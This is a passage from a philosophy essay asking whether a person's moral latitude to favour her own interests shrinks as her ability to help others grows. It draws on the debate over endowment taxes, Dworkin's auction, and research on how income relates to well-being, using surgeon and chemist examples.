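A defender of constancy can build on both accounts. Lazar thinks moral status probably rests on the capacity for reason, and that some animals may have it to a lesser degree. But a person does not gain or lose status by becoming good at surgery. A brilliant surgeon is no more a mere resource for improving the world than a mediocre one is. Giving her less claim to her own life because she is more useful would mean treating her usefulness as what matters about her.

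This is a good argument against lowering the weight that a person may give her own interests as her skill grows, but it does not establish how large that weight should be. Like Woollard's condition for owning something, Lazar's argument requires only a weight above 1, and he says that it leaves open exactly what our options are.

### The people left unhelped

The surgeon's patients are separate persons too, and her enjoyable evening does not compensate them for what they lose. Kagan made a similar point against Kamm. He said that on Kamm's account people have the privilege that nobody may use them for the sake of others, while on his they have the privilege of giving others reasons to make sacrifices for their sake. He asked which was better. A patient who will die without the surgeon would surely prefer the second, which gives the surgeon a reason to go to the hospital.

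David Sobel made a related criticism of the demandingness objection. People who raise it count what the helper would lose under a duty to help, but not what others would lose if she were permitted to refuse. Sobel argued that they are already relying on the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty applies to the person who has it, so only its effects on her can make it demanding. For example, a duty not to kill an innocent person to save oneself is demanding even though it only requires *allowing* one's own death. This seems right about what "demanding" means, but it does not help a defender who appeals to the separateness of persons, which is a fact about the patients as much as about the surgeon.

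Lazar accepts that the patients' status limits the surgeon's options. Because they matter unconditionally and their well-being matters, she must sometimes make reasonable sacrifices for them. He rejects Warren Quinn's suggestion that such a duty would make her body a means to moral ends, and he finds it outrageous that she could always refuse when the sacrifice would be slight.

It is harder to say whether "reasonable" depends on capability, because Lazar calls measuring reasonable costs a "fraught and complex question" and does not try to settle it. But he says that a person may not pursue her own interests when a relatively small burden would let her advance other people's interests much more. How much they would gain depends on what she is able to do, so a burden that would be unreasonable to ask of a clumsy surgeon could be reasonable to ask of a skilled one, although they have the same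 status.

Lazar also argues that if some number of lives is large enough to justify killing one person, some number must be large enough to require someone to give up her own life, and a smaller number must be enough to require a smaller sacrifice. He therefore finds it implausible to hold, as some philosophers do, that one may kill one person to save enough others but that nobody is ever required to bear a cost to help. If he is right, morality can require any sacrifice when enough people need it, and equal status cannot guarantee constant latitude.

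Lazar has few objections to a narrower view, on which people owe one another only the help that preserves their capacity for rational agency. On this view, a comedian would have no duty to cheer up millions of viewers, but a surgeon would still have a duty to treat patients who might die. Lazar thinks that people could ordinarily meet everyone's basic needs without sacrificing too much, and that so many needs go unmet today because the global rich lack the political will. A capable person would still have to ask how much of the work that others leave undone she must do herself.

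### Comparing claims one person at a time

If Rawls is right that utilitarians wrongly merge people's desires into one system, it may also be wrong to merge their claims to be helped. We could instead compare the agent's loss with each other person's loss separately, and require her to help only if at least one of those people has a strong enough claim. In the test L ≤ M × C, L would then be the largest loss to any one other person instead of the total loss.

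Suppose a physiotherapist values her evening at 1 unit and M is 10. At first she could spend the evening teaching exercises to one patient with a sore back, who would otherwise lose 3 units. Later she either becomes able to broadcast the class to a thousand such patients or learns a treatment that would spare a single patient a loss of 30 units.

| What she can do | Total loss if she stays at home | Largest loss to one person | Adding the claims | Comparing them one at a time |
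|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach one patient | 3 | 3 | May stay at home | May stay at home |
| Teach a thousand patients | 3,000 | 3 | Must work | May stay at home |
| Give one patient the new treatment | 30 | 30 | Must work | Must work |

If she can help a thousand people instead of one, the strongest individual claim against her is unchanged, so she keeps her evening. With the new treatment, she must give it up, because one patient now has much more to lose if she doesn't help. Comparing individual claims therefore protects people who become able to help more people, but not those who become able to do far more for someone they could already help.

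Constant latitude in this sense is not always good for the agent. Each of the chemist's patients badly needs the medicine. If one patient's claim is strong enough to keep her at work, she had to stay even when she could help only ten people. If it isn't, she may take her holiday even when she could help a thousand. If a single death is enough to keep Superman at his turbine, he can't leave on either method.

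Many people will think that the other 990 patients must make *some* difference. The one-by-one comparison also gives odd results when the agent's own interests are not at stake. Suppose the physiotherapist is going to teach this evening anyway, and can teach either one patient or a different thousand without giving up anything more herself. The strongest claims on each side are equal, so the comparison gives her no reason to choose the thousand. A defender could use numbers to break the tie, but would then have to explain why they don't matter when she would rather stay at home.

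One compromise is to add up only claims that are serious enough compared with what the other side would lose. This could explain why no number of football fans outweighs Jones's electric shocks. But it would not protect the physiotherapist's evening, because each of her thousand patients would lose three times as much as she would.

Even the strict comparison protects people with wider reach from greater demands only when those they can newly help are no needier than those they could already help. But someone who can reach more people is more likely to reach someone in desperate need. A billionaire who can send money anywhere faces the strongest claim in the world that money can meet, while a cleaner may face only her neighbours' claims.

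Comparing claims one at a time also doesn't limit how often a person has to help. If a different patient needs treatment each evening, the physiotherapist must work every evening, even though no patient has a stronger claim than the first.

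## Whether limits set by impact penalize the capable

Two chemists each take a two-week holiday because they love hill-walking, and both know that patients elsewhere are short of medicine. By working instead, one could supply ten patients, and the other, who knows a better method, could supply a thousand. If a prerogative ends once others would lose too much, the limit may fall somewhere between ten patients and a thousand. The first chemist then does nothing wrong by going, but the second does, although she goes for the same reason and would give up no more by staying. She might complain that the limit penalizes her for being good at her job.

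Ability often affects what people must do, and no one objects. If two people ignore a drowning child to finish their lunch, and only one of them can swim, only the swimmer has wrongly failed to dive in. Nobody thinks the duty to rescue penalizes swimmers. A critic could also deny that the two chemists do the same thing, since one leaves ten people without medicine and the other leaves a thousand. To show that the second chemist is penalized, a defender of constancy has to say what fair treatment would be and how her treatment falls short of it. Tax lawyers and economists have debated this in the most detail, because some of them would like, at least in theory, to tax people on their abilities.

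### Taxing what people could earn

An endowment tax is based on the most a person could earn rather than what she does earn. In 1888 Francis Walker, the first president of the American Economic Association, called it the only just form of taxation in theory, because a tax on actual earnings rewards idleness and wasted opportunities. *Taxing Endowment* (Zelenak 2006), a survey of the debate, includes a later example from the economist David Bradford, in which a professional quarterback plays only at weekends and earns less than an unskilled man who works very hard at a menial job. Bradford thought the quarterback should ideally pay more tax, because he could have done the other man's job as well as his own.

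Economists like the idea because nobody can reduce the tax by working less. Under an income tax of 30%, someone who could earn $100 in an hour but values the hour at $80 will stay at home, since she would keep only $70. The work would have been worth $20 more than her leisure, and nobody gets that $20. The tax also appeals to egalitarians who think governments should correct inequalities due to luck but not those due to choice. If two people have the same abilities and one chooses an easier life, these egalitarians have little reason to tax her less.

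Suppose a philosopher earns $80,000 a year but could earn $400,000 as a lawyer. Under a 30% endowment tax, she would owe $120,000 whichever job she took. A colleague who earns the same salary and could not earn more in any other job would owe $24,000.

| | Most they could earn | Actual earnings | Tax at 30% of potential | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, teaching | $80,000 | $80,000 | $24,000 | $56,000 |
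| Philosopher, teaching | $400,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | −$40,000 |
| Philosopher, practising law | $400,000 | $400,000 | $120,000 | $280,000 |

The philosopher would have to practise law to pay the tax, while her colleague could go on teaching. At a lower rate of 10%, she would owe $40,000 and could live modestly on the rest of her salary. But even a low rate is too much for someone who earns only a tiny fraction of what she could. *A Philosophical Objection to the Optimal Tax Model* (Sugin, 2010) compares an investment banker who earns $1 million with a disaster-relief worker of equal ability who earns $40,000. A 3% tax on what they could earn takes $30,000 from each, which makes little difference to the banker but leaves the relief worker with $10,000. At 5%, she would owe more than she earns and would have to find other work.

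John Rawls rejected endowment taxes for this reason. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he wrote that such a tax would force able people into well-paid occupations and "interfere with their liberty to conduct their life" within the bounds of justice. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel thought being made to do something one dislikes was less of a problem than being left with "literally one option in life".

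### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin called this danger the slavery of the talented in a 1981 article. He imagined shipwreck survivors dividing a desert island's resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. The division is equal only if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own, which Dworkin called the envy test.

Brown's *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (2010) explains why the auction would fail the envy test if it also included the survivors' labour, to make up for their differences in talent. Adrian is a gifted farmer and Claude is not, so the others will bid a great deal for Adrian's labour and very little for Claude's. Adrian can keep control of his time only by outbidding them, which takes most of his clamshells. If he then writes mediocre poetry instead of farming, he has little besides his free time. Claude can buy his own time cheaply, write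 equally mediocre poetry, and still bid for land, so Adrian will envy him.

Adrian's poetry has become hard to justify because other people want his vegetables, just as the abler chemist's holiday has become hard to justify because other people want her medicine. The only thing either of them did to cause this was to be good at something.

Dworkin therefore left talents out of the auction. Instead, he asked what insurance people would buy against having little earning power if they all faced the same risk. If they bought a lot of coverage at a flat premium, the same problem would return, because someone who turned out to have a film star's gifts could pay only by acting full-time. Dworkin expected people to prefer premiums that took a rising share of their actual income. A tax system modelled on such insurance would tax the philosopher on her $80,000.

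Brown points out that the film star differs from Adrian in two ways. Nobody else owns the film star's labour, and he chose to gamble on a high level of insurance. Nobody else owns the chemist's labour either, because a duty to help her patients does not give them ownership of it. But like Adrian, she never agreed to take the risk.

### Whether the objection condemns all taxes

Stark (2005), in *Enslaving the Beachcomber*, argued that anyone who accepts Rawls's objection must also accept Nozick's claim that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. He imagined a sculptor and a corporate lawyer who could each earn $500,000 a year practising law. The sculptor wants to spend all his time on pieces he will never sell. The lawyer wants to work all year to buy a $500,000 painting. An endowment tax of 20% makes the sculptor spend a fifth of his time practising law. An income tax of 20% leaves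 the lawyer with only enough for a $400,000 painting. Each loses a fifth of what he wanted, and Stark saw no difference in kind or degree between the two losses of liberty.

If he is right, liberals who favour redistribution must either accept endowment taxes as a moral ideal or join Nozick in rejecting ordinary taxes on earnings. They could avoid the choice by valuing time outside the market more than time in it, but many also believe governments should be neutral between ideas of the good life.

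The argument assumes that the sculptor can practise law one day in five at the full rate of pay. Zelenak thinks that film stars can do something like this, since one film might take ten weeks, but that most talented people can't. Murphy and Nagel assumed that the sculptor would have to practise law full-time. He would then lose nearly all his time for sculpture, which Zelenak thinks is a far greater interference with liberty than having to buy a cheaper painting. Zelenak concludes that the two sides disagree about how labour markets work rather than about any principle.

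The philosopher's case supports him. Suppose a law firm would employ her for three-tenths of the year at the full rate. She would earn $120,000, which would cover her tax, and teach for the rest of the year at seven-tenths of her salary. That would leave her with $56,000, exactly what her colleague keeps after tax. She would have reason to resent the months spent on contracts, but calling her a slave would be an exaggeration.

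Louis Kaplow suggested limiting an endowment tax to 90% of what a person actually earns. The philosopher would then owe $72,000 if she taught. Nobody would force her to practise law, but she could hardly live on the remaining $8,000. A rule can leave someone an option in name while making it almost worthless, which is one reason counting the options a tax removes is a poor way to measure liberty.

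Olson (2010), in *The endowment tax puzzle*, argues that an endowment tax is wrong because of *which* options it closes, not because it closes more of them than other taxes do. To explain why it is wrong, we must first know which options people have a legitimate moral claim to. This may help the philosopher, who can say that people have a stronger claim to choose their occupation than to buy expensive paintings. It helps the chemist much less, because she would have to show that she has a legitimate claim to her holiday even when a thousand patients need her, which is what she was trying to establish. Olson also accepts that her answer makes the present income tax impermissible.

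Sam (2019), in *Endowment Taxation and Equality of Resources*, considers two replies to Stark. The first is that endowment taxes distribute losses of liberty more objectionably than income taxes do, and the second is that they cause greater losses in total. He then discusses Daniel Markovits, who tried to use Dworkin's insurance to reconcile taxes on ability with freedom of occupation. Markovits imagined people who know their own skills but not what the market will pay for them. They would not insure up to the average wage, because everyone who turned out to be above the average would then have to work as hard as they could at whatever paid best. Using American wages from 1999, Markovits estimated that they would insure only up to a level more than 25% below the average.

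Sam argues that this attempt fails. In some circumstances, Dworkin's scheme would take from disabled people to give to able-bodied ones and impose weaker obligations on richer societies. It also rules out the slavery of the talented only if some doubtful factual assumptions are true. He concludes that the aim of correcting for luck cannot be fully reconciled with respect for liberty. In a later article, *From Each According to Their Ability?* (2022), he rejects taxing ability even as an ideal, because it would be too burdensome and unfair to some people.

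Mazor (2016), in *Can liberal egalitarians protect the occupational freedom of the economically talented?*, doubts that the usual arguments protect the philosopher. He considers Dworkin's point about envy, Rawls's priority for basic liberties, and the difficulty of finding out what people could earn, and finds that none of these is enough to rule out taxes that force people into particular jobs. The envy argument could fail, for example, if the philosopher found law tolerable. She might not envy her colleague, since she would have $280,000 to his $56,000, but the tax would still have driven her out of philosophy.

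Mazor suggests that the real reason to reject such taxes may be that they use people as means. This objection fits a government that pushes the philosopher into practicing law for the revenue better than it fits the chemist's duty to help, because nobody uses the chemist when she decides for herself that she ought to stay.

### From taxes to moral requirements

An impact cap also depends on what people could do, but it is harsher than a 30% tax. Suppose a cap forbids anyone to leave more than fifty patients without medicine to take a holiday. The less able chemist can still take her whole fortnight, but the more able one, who can supply about 71 patients a day, may take only about seventeen hours. The cap works like a tax that exempts a fixed amount and takes everything above it. Markovits described the level of insurance that nobody would choose in the same way. Even the generous duty to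 help that people might choose without knowing their own talents would probably leave a gifted chemist more than seventeen hours.

An endowment tax, like a cap, does not depend on how much it burdens the person. Under the tax, a philosopher who would be miserable as a lawyer owes as much as an equally gifted one who would only find the work dull.

Zelenak discusses correcting this for tax by subtracting the unpleasantness of the work from what a person could earn. Someone who turns down a job because she hates it would then owe no more than if she could not do it at all. He admits that this amounts to "killing the endowment tax in order to save it", since the simplest way to implement it would often be an ordinary income tax. Scheffler's formula already makes a similar correction by weighing the agent's loss, so the complaint about penalties is weaker against the formula than against a cap,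 but it still applies. Suppose a philosopher would be wretched as a lawyer and lose 20 units. If her loss is weighted by 10, she would have to go into law once doing so would spare others a loss of more than 200. A less gifted colleague who would be equally wretched in law could stay in philosophy, because he could not spare others that much.

A moral requirement can also avoid some of the errors of a tax. A tax office can't see what people could earn or how much they would dislike earning it, but the philosopher has a fair idea of both in her own case. Rawls asked at what time of life the authorities would assess a person's ability. The timing matters because she might have become a surgeon at twenty but can't at sixty. A tax on her lifetime potential would still charge her for it, whereas the formula compares only the acts open to her now.

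The most obvious difference is that the government enforces a tax. The philosopher may go to prison if she does not pay, while the chemist who goes on holiday when she ought not to may face only guilt and other people's disapproval. G. A. Cohen, who wanted talented people to do socially useful work without demanding extra pay, relied on this difference. He argued that someone who takes a job because she believes she ought to has acted freely. He compared such a duty with the prohibition on murder. If the prohibition restricts our freedom, we have no general objection to moral rules that do so, and if it doesn't, neither does a duty to do useful work.

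Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, replies that Cohen's comparison works only if such a duty exists. A possible reason to doubt it is that it would leave people too little freedom. Lang compares it to a rule against sex before marriage, which is implausible partly because it denies unmarried adults control over an important part of their lives. That rule would be no more plausible if everyone who believed in it obeyed it willingly. Casal (2013), in *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos*, draws on Joseph Raz to argue, also against Cohen, that a shared belief in such a duty can threaten occupational freedom even if no law enforces it.

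Lang seems right that a person's freedom can count against an alleged duty before we have settled whether she has that duty. But the comparison with enforced taxes makes the chemist's complaint look less serious. Much of the horror of talent slavery comes from the thought of debtors' prison. Without that threat, her remaining complaint is that she cannot do with a clear conscience something her colleague can.

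### Three standards for calling it a penalty

Under the cap, the more capable chemist may take seventeen hours off, while her colleague may take fourteen days. If everyone ought to have equal liberty, that difference is a penalty. The more capable chemist can supply a thousand patients, which her colleague cannot, but that option does little to make up for the lost time off if she wants to go walking.

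But exempting her may reduce other people's liberty. Stark argues that when a tax system protects one kind of activity, it shifts the loss of liberty to people who want to do something else, without reducing the total. The same can happen with medicine. If someone has to supply the thousand patients and the abler chemist goes on holiday, it will take a hundred ordinary chemists to replace her, and each of them will lose a fortnight. A defender of equal liberty would then have to explain why her fortnight matters more than theirs. If nobody replaces her, no other chemist loses any liberty, but the patients go without their medicine, which may be a far greater loss than a holiday.

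The complaint is simpler if the standard is equal sacrifice. John Stuart Mill held that equal taxation meant "equality of sacrifice", with nobody feeling more inconvenience from their share than anyone else. By this standard the cap penalizes the abler chemist, because she gives up nearly all her holiday while her colleague gives up none.

It is less clear that an endowment tax penalizes the capable. The journalist Mickey Kaus proposed that every eighteen-year-old do a year of government service. Zelenak regards this as an endowment tax paid in kind, even though it takes the same time from everyone, because a gifted person could have earned much more in that year. For someone with forty working years, it takes 2.5% of what she could earn in her life. Similarly, the philosopher who can practise law part-time works three-tenths of the year to pay her tax, and so does her colleague. If people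 can pay in proportion to their time, a tax on ability need not take more from the able in any way they would notice, except that they may have to do work they dislike.

Equal time would also suit the chemists better than the cap does. If each worked three days of the fortnight, the abler one would supply about 214 patients and her colleague about two. She would do a hundred times as much good without giving up any more. But nearly 800 patients she could have supplied would go without, and many people would think she should work longer for their sake. Sharing a task by equal sacrifice can also waste time, because others need a hundred fortnights to do what she can do in one.

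The third standard is equal well-being, which a tax based on ability can violate. In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees worked out which tax would produce the most total well-being if a government could observe everyone's ability and people differed in nothing else. Everyone would have the same amount to spend, but more able people would work longer hours because an hour of their work produces more. The most talented would therefore be the worst off. Zelenak suspects that few people would remain utilitarians if they had to accept this. Similarly, the surgeon would be worse off than her less skilled colleagues if she had to give up every evening while they kept theirs and their lives were otherwise like hers.

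The economist Richard Musgrave proposed a way to avoid it. Zelenak illustrates the proposal with two people who each have 4,000 hours a year to divide between work and leisure. One can earn $60 an hour and the other $10. To give them equal potential incomes, the government would have to transfer $100,000 from the first to the second. The first might then work 3,333 hours to have $100,000 left to spend, while the second could have the same amount without working. Musgrave would transfer only enough to make them equally well off. If both would be as happy with $140,000 and 1,000 hours of leisure as with $40,000 and 4,000 hours, a transfer of $40,000 is enough. The first person works 3,000 hours and keeps $140,000, the second receives $40,000 without working, and neither has reason to envy the other.

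If equal well-being is the right standard, a gifted person can have heavier duties than other people without being penalized, so long as her life remains as good as theirs. A surgeon who loves her work might give up many evenings before her life became worse than other people's. Superman's life would become worse than theirs soon after he started turning the turbine. The standard therefore gives able people some protection, but it doesn't keep their latitude constant, because the surgeon may still lose evenings that a less gifted colleague keeps.

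The standard of equal well-being also protects capable people unevenly. A brilliant surgeon who is miserable for reasons unconnected with her work might owe her patients nothing, while an equally brilliant but cheerful one might owe them most of her evenings. Zelenak's discussion of distaste for work raises a related difficulty. Suppose two philosophers turn down law, one because she hates it and the other because she loves teaching, though she would not mind law. Zelenak thinks it may be fair to tax the second on what she could earn as a lawyer, since her love of teaching makes her at least as well off as the higher salary would. Yet she would lose a great deal by leaving philosophy. Scheffler's formula protects her because of that loss, while the standard of equal well-being does not protect her, because her life is already good.

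### Talent as luck

Nobody deserves the talents they were born with. A critic might therefore say that the chemist can't complain about having to use hers for other people, any more than an heir can complain about a tax on an inheritance he didn't earn.

But she did not choose the burdens of her talent either. She did not decide that thousands of people would fall ill, or that her method would be so much better than anyone else's. If it is unfair for luck to make a person better off than others, it is hard to see why it is fair for luck to make her worse off. This happens to Adrian in Dworkin's auction, where his talent leaves him poorer than Claude.

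One reply is that Adrian is worse off only because he wants to write poetry, and people are responsible for their expensive tastes. If he enjoyed farming, he would have no complaint. Brown answers that people need a real choice of occupation, with reasonable leisure and a decent income, to work out what makes their lives worth living. Markovits answers instead that a person may be content with her tastes and still want to insure against living in a world where they are expensive, and Zelenak finds this convincing. The chemist, for example, has no wish to stop loving hill-walking, but she is unlucky to live at a time when so many people need her.

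The critic's point about luck shows that a talented person has no special right to the advantages her talent brings, so requiring her to share some of them is not a penalty. But it doesn't show that it is acceptable to leave her with less than people who never had the talent. The point also applies poorly to skills that owe much to effort. If two students are equally gifted but only one studies for ten years and becomes a surgeon, her greater usefulness is not simply luck. Stark objects to using a *trained* lawyer as an example for this reason, noting that a pure endowment tax should arguably count only native ability.

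Hasen (2006), in *Liberalism and Ability Taxation*, rejects endowment taxes on the broader ground that they are incompatible with liberal political theories in general. In his view, a society may tax income because people produce it by cooperating, but an unused ability is not a product of cooperation. Zelenak replies that unused earning power may measure other benefits of cooperation. For example, a law professor who could earn far more practicing law has a pleasant job that exists only because of universities, students and substantial public funding. Hasen's argument concerns what people owe society in return for its benefits. It can't settle what the chemist owes patients simply because they are ill, since a duty to help them need not depend on having received anything.

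People of modest ability can make the same complaint as the gifted. Dworkin's insurance charges premiums on what people actually earn but pays out only according to what they could earn. Brown compares Jane, who could earn more than most of the islanders, with John, who can just about earn the insured amount. Jane can take an easier job and still live decently. John can't, because if he works less than he can, the insurers will pay him nothing on the grounds that he could have earned more. Many real welfare systems work this way. Zelenak notes that refusing benefits to an able-bodied person who doesn't work, while paying them to a disabled person, is equivalent to a tax on the ability to earn a low wage. Anyone who thinks it wrong to judge the surgeon by what she could do should be uneasy about judging John the same way.

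### Hiding an ability or leaving it undeveloped

An endowment tax avoids discouraging work only if people can't change or conceal the ability that the government taxes. Stark points out that if the government judged earning power by education, people would get less education. Mirrlees suggested, rather casually, that a tax based on IQ scores might avoid this problem because people value high scores for prestige. Zelenak thinks a modest tax based on American college admission test scores would work even better, since few students would deliberately do badly and risk losing a place at a good university.

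Moral limits on prerogatives can also discourage people from developing their abilities. Suppose a student will have 3,000 free evenings over her career, each worth 1 unit to her. Training as a surgeon would be a sacrifice of 1,000 units, but she could then spare patients a loss of 12 units each evening by working. If we ignore her daytime work, declining to train saves her 4,000 units in all, and patients lose 36,000. If she may give her own losses 10 times the weight of other people's, she may decline, because 36,000 is less than 40,000. Once she has trained, however, she can't recover the 1,000 units. Each evening she must weigh a loss of 12 to her patients against 10 for herself, so she has to work every evening.

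The student can keep her evenings by staying unskilled, and Scheffler's formula permits this. In the enhancement pill case, by contrast, refusing to become more capable did not restore the permission. If the student would gladly train and give up two evenings in three, but not all of them, the formula gives her a reason to choose another career. She might train under a rule that let surgeons keep every third evening, and patients would then gain 24,000 units instead of nothing.

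A consequentialist could accept this argument, since it justifies free time by its effects on patients. But it supports only as much free time as it takes to persuade people to train, which might be very little if surgeons are well paid or enjoy their work. Heavier duties would also discourage only conscientious people from training, because a student who intends to ignore her duties can become a surgeon and still go home every evening. A tax would affect her too.

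A moral requirement is harder to escape by hiding an ability. If the second chemist keeps her method secret, nobody will ask her to cancel her holiday, but she will still know that she could help the thousand patients. She might do better to publish the method. If enough other chemists learned it and were willing to make the medicine, few patients would go without because of her absence, and she could take her holiday.

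## Whether the gains from self-interest grow as well

In the examples so far, greater ability has let people do more for others but not for themselves. The surgeon's evening off is worth 1 unit to her however skilled she is, and the chemist enjoys the hills no more for having found a better method. But many capable people also have more to gain by pleasing themselves. A famous singer can raise more for charity than an unknown one, and she can also choose her venues, buy a house by the sea and pay someone to do her accounts. If the gains from self-interest grow along with the power to help, a prerogative might not shrink at all.

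The claim that gains from self-interest grow with capabilities can support two different arguments. A defender of prerogatives can say that if the agent's gain grows in proportion to other people's loss, a fixed weight on her own interests leaves her as free as before. A defender of impact caps, which end a permission once others would lose more than a fixed amount, can say that the agent's larger gains make up for what she loses under the cap, so the cap doesn't penalize her. The first argument works only if her gain from the particular act keeps pace with her power to help, while the second requires only that her life as a whole go better.

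### How fast her own stake must grow

An evening on the sofa is no more pleasant for a brilliant surgeon than for a mediocre one, so suppose that she spends her free evenings on private cosmetic operations instead. Her fees rise with her skill and use up everything the operations are worth to her clients, so she alone is better off. Her hospital patients still lose 2k if she does not come in, where k is how many times more good she can do in an evening than when she started. Let s be what the evening is worth to her, starting at 1. With M, the weight on her own good, at 10, she may keep the evening as long as

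2k ≤ 10 × s

If s grows in proportion to k, the test becomes 2k ≤ 10k, which is true for any k, so her permission never lapses. If s grows as the square root of k, the test becomes 2k ≤ 10√k, and her permission lapses once k exceeds 25. If s is 1 + ln k, each doubling of her skill adds the same amount to what the evening is worth to her, and her permission lapses once k exceeds about 20.

| How her stake grows | Her stake when k is 10 | Highest k at which she may stay away, weight of 10 alone | The same with a cap of 10 added |
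|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| As 1 + ln k | 3.3 | About 20 | 5 |
| As √k | 3.2 | 25 | 5 |
| In proportion to k | 10 | No limit | 5 |

Her stake can grow more slowly than her patients' losses. With these numbers, the permission never lapses if her stake grows by at least 0.2 units for each unit added to k, because 10 times 0.2 covers the 2 units that her patients lose. But her stake has to keep growing without limit. If the evening can never be worth more than 20 units to her, she must go in once k passes 100.

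The cap of 10 ends her permission when k is above 5 in every row, because the cap doesn't depend on s. If k is 10 and her stake has grown in proportion, the cap requires her to give up 10 units to produce 20 for her patients. When k was 1, she could refuse to give up 1 unit to produce 2. The ratio is the same in both cases, so anyone who thought her refusal was reasonable when k was 1 needs to explain why it is unreasonable when k is 10. A defender of the cap can answer that 20 units is a lot for patients to lose, but the cap doesn't account for the fact that 10 units is also a lot for her to lose.

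The argument about ratios is therefore a good objection to caps if her stake grows. But it would also excuse the owner of a thousand polluting factories, unless a separate rule forbids harming others.

### Income and well-being

Most of the evidence on what people gain from more power to please themselves is about money. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans, who answered yes or no to questions such as whether they had felt happy for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

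*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) uses about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans aged 18 to 65. At random moments, typically three times a day for several weeks, participants answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones, using a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", scored from 0 to 100. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so a rise from $50,000 to $100,000 went with about the same gain in happiness as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000.

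Happiness did level off with income among the least happy people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 points per unit of log income below $100,000 and only 0.34 above it, too little to distinguish from zero. The slope hardly changed at the 30th percentile and became steeper among the happiest people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery remaining above $100,000 may come from things money does not relieve, such as bereavement or depression. They think the 2010 survey missed the continued rise among happier people because so many answered yes to every question about good feelings that their answers did not separate the moderately happy from the very happy.

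Income has a small effect on happiness. Median happiness differed by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or a little over 1 point per doubling of income. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect as a weekend, and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

Researchers still disagree about what happens at high incomes. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, objected that the $100,000 dividing line came from the older study, not the new data. When he estimated the line from the new data, it fell between $175,000 and $250,000, and happiness was flat above it for happy and unhappy people alike. But his model allows happiness to jump at the line. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, required the two parts of the curve to meet, and average happiness then continued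 to rise above $200,000. The best-fitting bend moved to $500,000, beyond which the estimated slope was negative but indistinguishable from zero. Only 1.2% of the sample earned that much, and the data grouped them all in one bracket. Derlin and colleagues conclude that whether and where happiness levels off depends heavily on the choice of model.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) covers higher incomes, comparing 33,269 Americans with two groups of rich people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, while the rich groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the rich and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. This effect is larger than in the phone studies, but the rich groups rated their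 satisfaction with life, not how they felt from moment to moment, and the group of 49 is a small sample. The data came from earlier studies of millionaires and of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans.

None of these comparisons shows that money made anyone happier, since cheerful people may earn more. Lotteries offer a better test because winning is random. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players for *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018) and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

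Experiments that give people cash have had mixed results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, gave 107 Germans €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 who did not receive it. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, and most of the overall improvement in well-being remained 18 months after the payments stopped. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, in *How Effective Is (More) Money*, gave some of 5,243 Americans in poverty a single payment of $500 or $2,000 and found no evidence that the money improved the outcomes they had chosen to measure over the next 15 weeks. Another American trial paid $1,000 a month for three years and found almost no benefit to mental health. Bohmann and colleagues think their participants may have gained more because all of them lived alone at the start and controlled the whole payment.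 Everyone in the German trial had a below-average income, so its results are little evidence of how much wealthy people gain from more money.

### What the evidence implies for the surgeon

If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the surgeon's stake may not grow at all as her skill grows, though one might expect it to grow as 1 + ln k. On a logarithmic scale, the value of a small addition to someone's income depends roughly on its share of that income. Suppose she earns $200,000 a year at the hospital by day and $20,000 from private operations in the evenings, so that the evenings bring in one-eleventh of her income. If her skill and all her pay double, she earns $400,000 by day and $40,000 in the evenings, which is still one-eleventh. Each evening is worth as much to her as before, so the permission ends when k passes 5, as it did when she spent her evenings on the sofa.

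Her stake grows only if the evening fees rise faster than the rest of her income. Suppose her daytime salary stays at $200,000 while the fees grow in proportion to k. When k is 10, the evenings bring in half her income instead of one-eleventh, so an evening is worth about 5.5 units to her. When k is 45, they bring in nine-elevenths, so an evening is worth 9 units to her, and her patients lose 90. At a weight of 10, a gain of 9 can justify a loss of at most 90, so if k rose any further she would have to give up at least some evenings. The fees can never make up more than all of her income, so an evening can never be worth more than 11 units to her.

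Rich people may be happier partly because they have more than their neighbours. If so, some of the surgeon's gain comes with a loss to other people, which belongs in L, the net loss to others. Relative wealth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Economic development and emotional well-being* links economic growth within 33 European countries to better everyday feelings, although the study contains no claim about causes.

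The scale may also hide some of the gain. Nobody can score above 100, so a person who starts at 60 could never report being ten times happier. Each further point near the top may also represent a larger gain in well-being than a point lower down. But the scale's limit gives little reason to think that well-being has no limit. Proportional growth requires her evening to become fifty times as good when her power to help becomes fifty times as great, and the studies of income show nothing close to that.

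These studies also measure only money. A minister of health can help far more people than she could as a backbencher, but her salary may rise only a little, and she has less time to enjoy it. A doctor who learns a faster way to treat cholera may earn nothing extra. We can't infer from the effect of income on happiness what people gain from office, fame, physical strength or skill. Each of these might improve a person's life more than money does, or make it worse.

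### Projects and comforts

As people become more capable, what they gain from their projects may grow more than what they gain from comforts. Buying ever better mattresses soon stops making much difference, but a composer who could once write only songs may become able to write an opera, and giving up the opera could be a much greater loss than giving up the songs.

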